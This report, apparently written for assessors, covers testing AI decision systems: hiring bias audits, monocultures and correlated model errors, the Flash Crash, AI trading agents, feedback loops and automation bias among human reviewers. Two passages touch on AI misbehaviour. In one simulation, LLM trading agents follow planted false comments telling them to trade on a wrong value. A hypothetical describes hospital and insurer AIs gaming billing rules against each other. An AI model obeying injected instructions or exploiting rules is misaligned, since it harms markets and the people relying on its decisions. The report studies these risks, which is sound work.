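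Researchers who vary one trait to test for bias can easily change more than they intended. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work histories identical, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average, by about 1% to 3%. But the wording also differed, with men described as "decisive", for instance, and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test with the same wording for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it played a senior expert.

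Two runs can also differ by chance, so Keita and colleagues resubmitted some prompts unchanged to see how much the answers varied. An assessor who skips this step may mistake random variation for discrimination.

### Are newer models less biased?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same paired test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no on whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. The race test used 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

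Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers can show a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total. To test whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test, which subtracts 1 from the difference, squares the result and divides by the number of differing pairs. This gives 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the corresponding counts were 871 and 904, which give a value of 0.6.

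| Model and release | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | none detected | none detected | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women | 5.9% |

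No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male candidates. Most favoured Black and female candidates, including the newest model in the audit. It is therefore clearer that the bias changed direction than that it disappeared, and an employer can't tell from a model's release date which candidates it favours. The trend also starts from a single 2023 model. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

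GPT-5.4-mini has no detectable race gap on average, but the last column of the table shows that changing the name changed its answer in 7.4% of pairs, more often than with GPT-3.5-turbo. These changes cancel out between the groups, but each one decides whether somebody gets an interview. Any change of name might have the same effect on borderline candidates, and testing pairs of two white or two Black names would show whether it does. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models summarised nearly a million résumés. The facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied with the name, mainly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this produced instability in both directions, which a conventional fairness audit might miss.

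An assessor's conclusion about bias can also depend on which outcome they measure. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini invited women to interviews more often than men. In the study by Keita and colleagues, the same model estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average, though the difference in wording contributed to that gap. An employer who tested only the invitations could conclude that the model favoured women, and then use it to set pay without knowing that it might estimate lower salaries for them.

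### When a better prediction makes discrimination worse

A model can pass all of these tests and still increase discrimination once people use it. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023), a working paper from Queen's University in Canada, shows how this can happen using a mathematical model of lending.

Each loan applicant has a true risk of default between 0 and 1, with the same distribution among white and minority applicants. A program predicts this risk with a random error that averages zero and is equally large for both groups. A loan officer refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5, but first adds 0.1 for every minority applicant out of prejudice or a false belief, so the limit for minority applicants is effectively 0.4.

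If predictions were perfect, the officer would always refuse a minority applicant whose true risk is 0.45 and always accept a white applicant with the same risk. A noisy program sometimes predicts a risk below 0.4 by accident, and the minority applicant gets the loan, which Khan calls being "saved by randomness". This happens 40% of the time when the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 16% of the time if a better program cuts the standard deviation to 0.05.

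The better program also stops accidentally refusing white applicants with the same risk, which widens the gap further. For people well away from the limits, the gap shrinks, because the officer's extra 0.1 rarely changes the outcome:

| True risk | Extra chance of refusal for a minority applicant, error of 0.2 | Same, error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15 points | 2 points |
| 0.45 | 20 points | 68 points |
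| 0.60 | 15 points | 2 points |

The total number of extra refusals depends on how many applicants fall near the limits. Suppose half of 100 minority applicants have a risk of 0.45, and the rest are divided equally between 0.30 and 0.60. The officer's bias then causes about 17 extra refusals with the noisy program and 35 with the precise one. If only ten applicants have a risk of 0.45, it causes about 15 with the noisy program and 9 with the precise one. Khan likewise finds that more precision can raise total discrimination, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect is larger when the old predictions were very noisy and the officer's bias is strong.

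The result depends on the officer adding the same 0.1 before and after the change. Khan defends this assumption for the short run, since officers may not know that the program has improved and seldom learn how their decisions turned out. But an officer who came to trust the better program and added only 0.02 would reduce the gap at a risk of 0.45 to about 12 points, smaller than with the noisy program. The model also assumes that the predictions are unbiased and that both groups have the same risks, and it doesn't apply where software makes the final decision. Khan offers no data on how often lenders meet these conditions.

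Even so, the argument affects how an assessor should respond when refusals of one group rise after a new system arrives. If the bias came from the officers, retraining an unbiased program would not help, but limiting the officers' discretion might. The reverse problem, in which people follow biased advice, requires testing the reviewers themselves.

### What tests of the model leave out

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects more broadly to judging a system by such tests. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". When Kentucky gave its judges a risk score to use in setting bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges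 in mixed urban areas did, while within any one county both groups gained about equally. A paired test of the score would have missed this disparity because it came from how judges responded to the score, not from the score itself.

A tool can also treat groups equally and still be useless. Narayanan reports that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one interview tool gave the candidate a much higher score. Rejecting applicants because the wall behind them is bare is a systematic error, but comparing results for men and women would not reveal it.

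Narayanan accepts statistical tests as diagnostics that can warn of a problem, and he credits public pressure over measured bias with some fixes, such as changes to how Facebook targets advertisements. But he objects to treating a good result as proof that the whole arrangement is fair.

An assessor's most basic check is whether the score predicts what it is supposed to predict among the people the system will judge. Records from each office can show how staff respond to the same score, which is how the difference in Kentucky arose. Appeals data should cover how many people contest a decision, how long they wait and how many succeed. These data can miss errors, since many of the people wronged by Robodebt never contested their debts.

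The threshold needs its own justification, because even an accurate score doesn't determine how much risk warrants a refusal or a night in jail. Narayanan cites a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Their answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, whom no existing tool can identify.

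He also wants organisations to count the cost of the work a system creates for people. A slightly more accurate model may be a worse choice if its decisions are harder to explain, because staff will spend more time on each appeal.

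## Checking whether many systems share an error or react to one another

When an employer wrongly rejects an applicant, she can usually apply to another, but that only helps if the next employer doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, each with a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is ½¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same program and it always gives them the same answer, the chance is one in two.

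She gets five wrong rejections on average in either situation, and a test of any single employer would find the same error rate. An assessor can see the difference only by comparing what several employers decided about the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most research on hiring algorithms looks at one employer at a time, although a shared supplier links the decisions of many.

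Researchers call it a monoculture when many organisations rely on the same or similar models. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the crop if every farmer plants the same one. The worst result for an individual is systemic exclusion, meaning rejection by every organisation they apply to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

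A monoculture can also hurt employers. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by all adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what they would otherwise use. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, attribute this loss to correlated errors.

In a simple example, two employers screen the same 100 strong applicants. Each employer's recruiters overlook 20 of them, but for unrelated reasons, so both overlook only four, and the other 96 get at least one interview. A screening program overlooks only ten. If both employers adopt it, they overlook the same ten. Each employer then finds 90 strong applicants instead of 80, but the number who get at least one interview falls from 96 to 90. If only one employer adopts the program, 98 get an interview.

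### How often different models make the same mistake

Organisations could avoid this by choosing different models, provided those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Accurate models agree when both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

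| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. On Helm, their regression implies that two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation less accurate.

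Models sold under different brand names can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and a better model may be better at ruling out the implausible ones. The reason two models agree makes little difference to a wrongly rejected applicant, but it affects the remedy. If a badly worded form misleads every model, rewriting the form might help, but buying a second model will not.

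The newest models in that study date from 2024. Ross and colleagues gave 64 trading scenarios to each of seven models, some from 2026. They removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

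The same experiment shows how little a second opinion may add. If N models have leftover responses with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of models grows. In the experiment, σ² was about 0.021 and ρσ² about 0.010. Averaging ten independent models would cut the variance to 0.002. Averaging ten models as alike as these leaves about 0.011, and adding more would not bring it below 0.010.

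### Who loses and who gains when employers use similar models

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the 20 firms used different language models, about 20% received none. If all 20 had used one model for the same job description, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have received none. Not all of these rejections are harmful, since some applicants were a poor fit for the job.

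Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that applicants can benefit when firms use similar models, and the simulation supports this. Firms fill their vacancies whichever model they use, so similar models change who gets hired but barely affect how many. With 30 vacancies and 60 applicants, successful applicants received more offers on average when all the firms used one model, and could choose a firm they liked better. That average excludes the half who were rejected, and it doesn't measure whether the same people are rejected again in the next round.

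Sending more applications also helped less when firms shared a model. When firms chose at random, a person who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as a person who applied to one. With a shared model, that person was only about twice as likely. This is good for people who lack the time to apply widely, but it weakens the usual remedy for a wrong rejection, which is to apply elsewhere.

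Firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest model from each company, even though these models made more similar errors than a random mix. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, so a firm should not choose a weaker model merely because it is different.

Firms can instead keep the better model and randomise some decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* discusses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument that people shut out everywhere can reasonably object to a monoculture if there is an easy way to reduce such exclusion without shifting it to somebody else. She prefers that individual firms randomise. Suppose ten firms share a model, and each separately interviews a random 10% of the people it rejects. Someone the model wrongly rejects then has a 65% chance of at least one interview. The drawback is that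 each firm also interviews 10% of the people the model was right to reject.

### Ten models compare the same candidates

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied whether similar models exclude some groups more than others. They used ten open models from ten developers, each in two versions: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a post-trained model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. Employers would normally use the post-trained version, and comparing the two shows which errors the later training may have introduced.

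The researchers wrote 760 hiring tasks, ten for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each task contained a vacancy and two fictitious candidates, and the model had to pick one for an interview. One candidate stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions, with a name typical of a Black or white man or woman and a graduation date that suggested an age under 35 or over 45. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten with that candidate listed first and ten with that candidate second, because models can favour a position in a list. Each model therefore made 121,600 decisions.

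Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. This would happen in about 1% of cases if each model were independently equally likely to favour either candidate, and in about half of cases if all ten always agreed.

| Result | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
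| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Post-training therefore tripled the exclusion rate, and exclusion became much more common for every group. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

Age accounted for most of the difference between groups. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Base models picked older candidates 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and the post-trained versions picked them 5.7 points less often. Eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates after post-training. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. A few unusual models accounted for most of the changes in how candidates were treated by race and sex. Most models slightly favoured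 Black and female candidates, much as Gao and colleagues found in their audit.

The researchers could trace where the age gap arose in Olmo 3 because its developer publishes intermediate versions of the model. The gap doubled, from about 5 to 10 points, during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in how the model responded to qualifications. A result from one model can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that developers may have trouble getting the improvement without the bias.

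### Better selection or shared prejudice?

Most of the extra agreement had nothing to do with race, sex or age. Bone and colleagues measured how closely each pair of models agreed on the candidates' other features, and found that post-training raised this correlation by 0.38 on average. It raised the correlation between their demographic biases by only 0.09. Qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3%, while demographic traits explained 1.6%, up from 1.5%. On this reading, the models agree more because they have become better at spotting the stronger candidate, which would often lead them to reject the same person.

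That reply explains much of the rise to 17.3%, but not the difference between age groups, because the same qualifications appeared with both graduation dates. The evidence for better selection is also indirect. Bone and colleagues measured how closely the wording of a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. They had no data on who would do the job well, and a model that selected candidates only for matching words would score highly on this measure.

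The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the method. When the researchers asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across groups for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. Older candidates again did worse. The study suggests that post-trained models agree more than base models and share a bias against older people, but its 17.3% figure is not a reliable forecast for any real labour market. The models were also fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and all received the same instructions, whereas real employers write their own.

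Discrimination by human employers is less uniform. Bone and colleagues cite a large 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which US employers called back applicants with typically Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with typically white names. The gap varied widely between firms, so an applicant who faced discrimination at one firm had a reasonable chance of fair treatment at another. If firms with a large gap and firms with none all switch to similar models, the average gap could fall while the remaining bias becomes harder to avoid by applying elsewhere.

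No single employer can measure this, because it sees only its own decisions. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard bias tests that show how much different firms' biases overlap. An organisation buying a system can at least ask the supplier which model it runs on and who else in the sector uses it. It can also run competing products on the same test cases and compare which cases each one gets wrong, as well as their scores.

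### How fast programs drove each other in the Flash Crash

Systems can also do harm together without sharing an error, if they react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The programs involved were ordinary trading software, not AI. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of a report in which staff from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events.

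Investors were nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company sold the contracts in 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell as many, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time.

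The rule is sensible as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold few contracts for long, were probably among the first to buy. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began selling what they had bought. They cut their holdings by only about 2,000 contracts, but traded nearly 140,000 in the process. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

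For example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders raise that volume to 30,000 by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program tries to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

The E-Mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

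By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause if prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many systems paused together that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder quotes of a penny, which market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities because the trade prices were at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

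People still disagree about which traders were most to blame. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the three days before. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit". Both views fit the regulators' account, in which the programs followed the rules their owners had set. Testing any one program on an ordinary day would probably have revealed little.

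An assessor can ask what signal a system reacts to and whether other systems can change that signal. The fund's program reacted to trading volume, which anyone trading quickly could raise. A faster benefits office repeats its error more often, whereas faster trading programs can react to one another many times before a person has understood the first reaction.

### Could AI agents cause a similar crash?

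Trading programs like these follow fixed rules. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions without step-by-step instructions, may react in ways their owners did not foresee. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was testing for such risks with scenarios and simulations, and rejected a committee's claim that it was waiting to see what happened. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the tests were to focus on herding, in which many traders move the same way at once.

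Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out its concerns in June at a European Central Bank forum. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that react alike to the same trigger could widen price swings when markets are already under stress. She asked whether regulators can observe and contain the combined behaviour of many firms' agents, and suggested studying market-wide limits or kill switches. She also thought it unlikely that a person could approve every action an agent takes.

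Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a signal that AI needs its own rules, after years in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient. Breeden herself was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability "may be needed".

The Bank is also a partner in *Project Logos*, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched in June 2026 with Germany's Bundesbank. The partners let language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. They want to learn what makes the agents act alike, whether acting alike amplifies price movements under stress, and how the agents compare with programs that follow simple rules. BIS lists the project as ongoing.

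Some evidence suggests that AI agents would be less prone to price bubbles than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), researchers put language models into a type of experimental market where human traders tend to create bubbles. The models mostly priced the asset near its true value and showed only a weak tendency towards bubbles. But their strategies also varied less than people's. Agents that ignore one another can still make the same trades if they interpret the news in the same way.

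Ross and colleagues published a simulation in September 2026 that shows both effects. They created a market for one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. At first, every trader bought and sold at random. They then replaced more and more of these traders with copies of a single language model, testing three models separately. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value ranged from about $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

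In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to $120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at less than $100 and sell when it should buy. The average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value with neutral comments, but only 42% to 68% did with the false ones when all the traders were AI.

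The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions. A real agent might have other sources, and a real market would contain several models and traders ready to profit from the mistake. The study gives limited support to the claim in its title. More capable models responded more alike in the first experiment, but the market experiment did not vary capability while holding everything else constant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, left the largest price gap even with accurate information, apparently because it traded more cautiously.

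The simulation shows why tests under normal conditions can mislead. The agents' tendency to act alike kept prices accurate when their information was right, but drove prices away from the true value when it was wrong. A firm testing its agent should therefore include cases where all the agents receive the same false information.

### When decisions create the data

Systems can also react to one another more slowly, through the records their decisions create. Ross and colleagues describe a possible case in medical billing, though they have no data on it. Hospitals use AI to write up treatments in ways that maximize payment, and insurers use AI to find reasons to refuse claims. If the hospitals' systems learn to exploit unclear billing rules, the insurers' systems will learn from those claims to refuse more, and the hospitals' systems will adapt to the refusals.

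A single system can also distort its own data. In 2018, Ensign and others studied this problem in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. The simplified example below shows how a small accident can grow into a systematic error.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. It has 100 patrols, and each records one crime per month on average wherever it goes. Each month, software moves five patrols to the district with more recorded crime. The police start with 50 patrols in each district and, by chance, record 52 crimes in North and 48 in South in the first month. The software therefore moves five patrols to North, which now has 55 to South's 45. The next month, the patrols will on average record 55 crimes in North and 45 in South. This seems to confirm the decision, and the software moves another five patrols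 to North.

| After | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded next month, North and South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 55 | 45 | 55 and 45 |
| 5 updates | 75 | 25 | 75 and 25 |
| 10 updates | 100 | 0 | 100 and 0 |

After ten updates, South has no patrols left, so there are no new records that could reveal the mistake. The software's forecasts would look accurate throughout, because police find crime wherever the software sends them. If South had recorded a few more crimes in the first month, all the patrols would have ended up there instead.

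The police have ten months to notice the distortion if they update the software monthly, but only ten days if they update it daily and each patrol still records enough crime to guide it. Faster updating can multiply harm even if the number of patrols stays the same, because each update starts from the distortion left by the last one.

In this example, simply dividing the recorded crimes by the number of patrols would stop the process. Both districts would show one crime per patrol, apart from chance differences, so the software would move patrols only in response to chance. Real records are harder to correct. Residents report some crimes themselves, which weakens the loop, but they may report less in a district where they distrust the police. Extra patrols may also deter some crimes or find fewer crimes each.

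A lender has a similar problem if its model refuses all self-employed applicants. It never learns which of them would have repaid, so retraining the model on the lender's own loans can't correct the error. The lender could approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and record whether they repay. It would probably lose money on some of these loans, but it would get the repayment records it needs to check whether the model is misjudging this group.

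## Testing whether human reviewers catch systematic errors

Many organisations that use software to judge people also have staff review its decisions. The more wrong decisions the reviewers stop, the less harm a systematic error does, and an organisation can measure how many they stop before it relies on them. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular case.

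### How to run the test

An assessor can mix decisions known to be wrong into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many the reviewers correct. *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 people, used a task that an office could copy. Participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports, along with values that an AI had extracted from the tables, and could accept each value or flag it as incorrect.

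A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

The planted cases should include the kind of error the assessor is worried about. To find out whether reviewers would notice a system that refuses all self-employed applicants, the assessor could plant 40 such refusals among several hundred sound decisions. The test would measure how many of the refusals reviewers correct and whether any reviewer reports that the errors have something in common. Correcting refusals one by one helps those applicants, but the system will keep making the mistake if nobody reports the pattern.

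Reviewers should not know which files are planted, and should have the same time per file as they will have in practice. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since someone who finds a mistake in every fifth file will probably look harder than someone who finds one a month. The planted files should be fictional, so that no real applicant suffers if a reviewer misses a planted error.

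The assessor also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its reviewers catch 40% of these errors, or 20, but they also overturn 4% of the 950 correct decisions, or 38. That leaves 30 old errors and 38 new ones. If the same staff would have got 80 cases wrong without the system, the comparison looks like this:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
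|---|---|
| People alone | 80 |
| System alone | 50 |
| System with human review | 68 |

This system makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. If they overturn 4% of correct decisions, they have to catch more than 76% of the wrong ones.

There may still be a reason to keep these reviewers. If all 50 of the system's errors affect the self-employed, the reviewers help 20 people whom the system would refuse every time. The reviewers' own 38 mistakes may be random, in which case a second application would correct most of them.

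In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to do well where people alone were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when its advice was wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involved much weaker systems than today's.

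*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a similar result. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors evidently failed to use much of the model's good advice, which is a different problem from following bad advice. An assessor would have missed this problem without also testing the model alone.

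### What the flight simulator experiments found

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight with people who had none. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button when they passed certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone.

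Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that all the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
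| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

An omission error is missing an event because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary information. Only one student who used the aid made no commission errors, and almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

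The aid still helped overall. Its users gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the other 12. An employer who looked only at the average would conclude that the users and the aid worked well together, even though the users corrected few of the aid's mistakes.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed it over instruments they knew to be accurate. A survey in which reviewers say they are sceptical of a system is therefore poor evidence that they check it.

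The participants were students operating a joystick, so the results may not apply to caseworkers. The aid's errors were also spread over different kinds of events. If the software's errors all affect the same kind of applicant, reviewers who fail to check in the same way will let them through for that group every time.

In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether working with a partner or training people about automation bias would reduce errors. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Omission errors matter for an office whose staff review only the cases that its software flags, because they never see the cases it wrongly passes. The test should therefore include planted errors among the passed cases as well as the flagged ones.

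### Experience and training

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on automation and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though the study of pairs suggests that training can reduce one part of it.

In their explanation, people with several things to do give less attention to the task that a machine seems to be handling. Because the machine is usually right, skipping a check rarely has consequences, which strengthens the habit. On this account, years of work with a reliable system can make a person check less. Reviewers can learn in training that the system may fail, but they will still have other work competing for their attention.

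A study of radiologists gives an idea of how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
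|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. These figures compare bad advice with good advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. It also notes that explanations of an AI's reasoning do not consistently help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

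Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, examined whether doctors adopted the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. When the researchers tried to tell apart the notes of doctors with and without its help, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in how the two groups took histories, examined patients, made diagnoses, ordered tests or planned treatment.

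The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. But a doctor who copied a correct diagnosis could write much the same note as one who reached it independently. An overall comparison of the notes cannot establish what the doctors would do with a wrong assessment. To test that, the researchers would need cases where they knew the chatbot had erred.

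### When hiring advice is biased

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to advice that favours one race. Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose three of five male candidates to interview for a job. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who paid attention would pick two candidates of one race and one of the other.

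Each participant made four such choices, with four minutes to read the résumés for each. They made the first without advice and the others with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. The severe bias recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For high-status jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

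| AI advice | Share of recommendations that favoured white candidates | Chance that participants picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | does not apply | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

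Without advice, these participants treated the races equally. With moderately biased advice, their choices became almost exactly as biased as the advice. They resisted only severely biased advice, and only slightly. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar.

Experience with hiring and familiarity with AI made no significant difference. People who thought the advice was good or important followed it more, but those who thought it was poor also changed their choices. When the advice severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, this group was still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than without advice.

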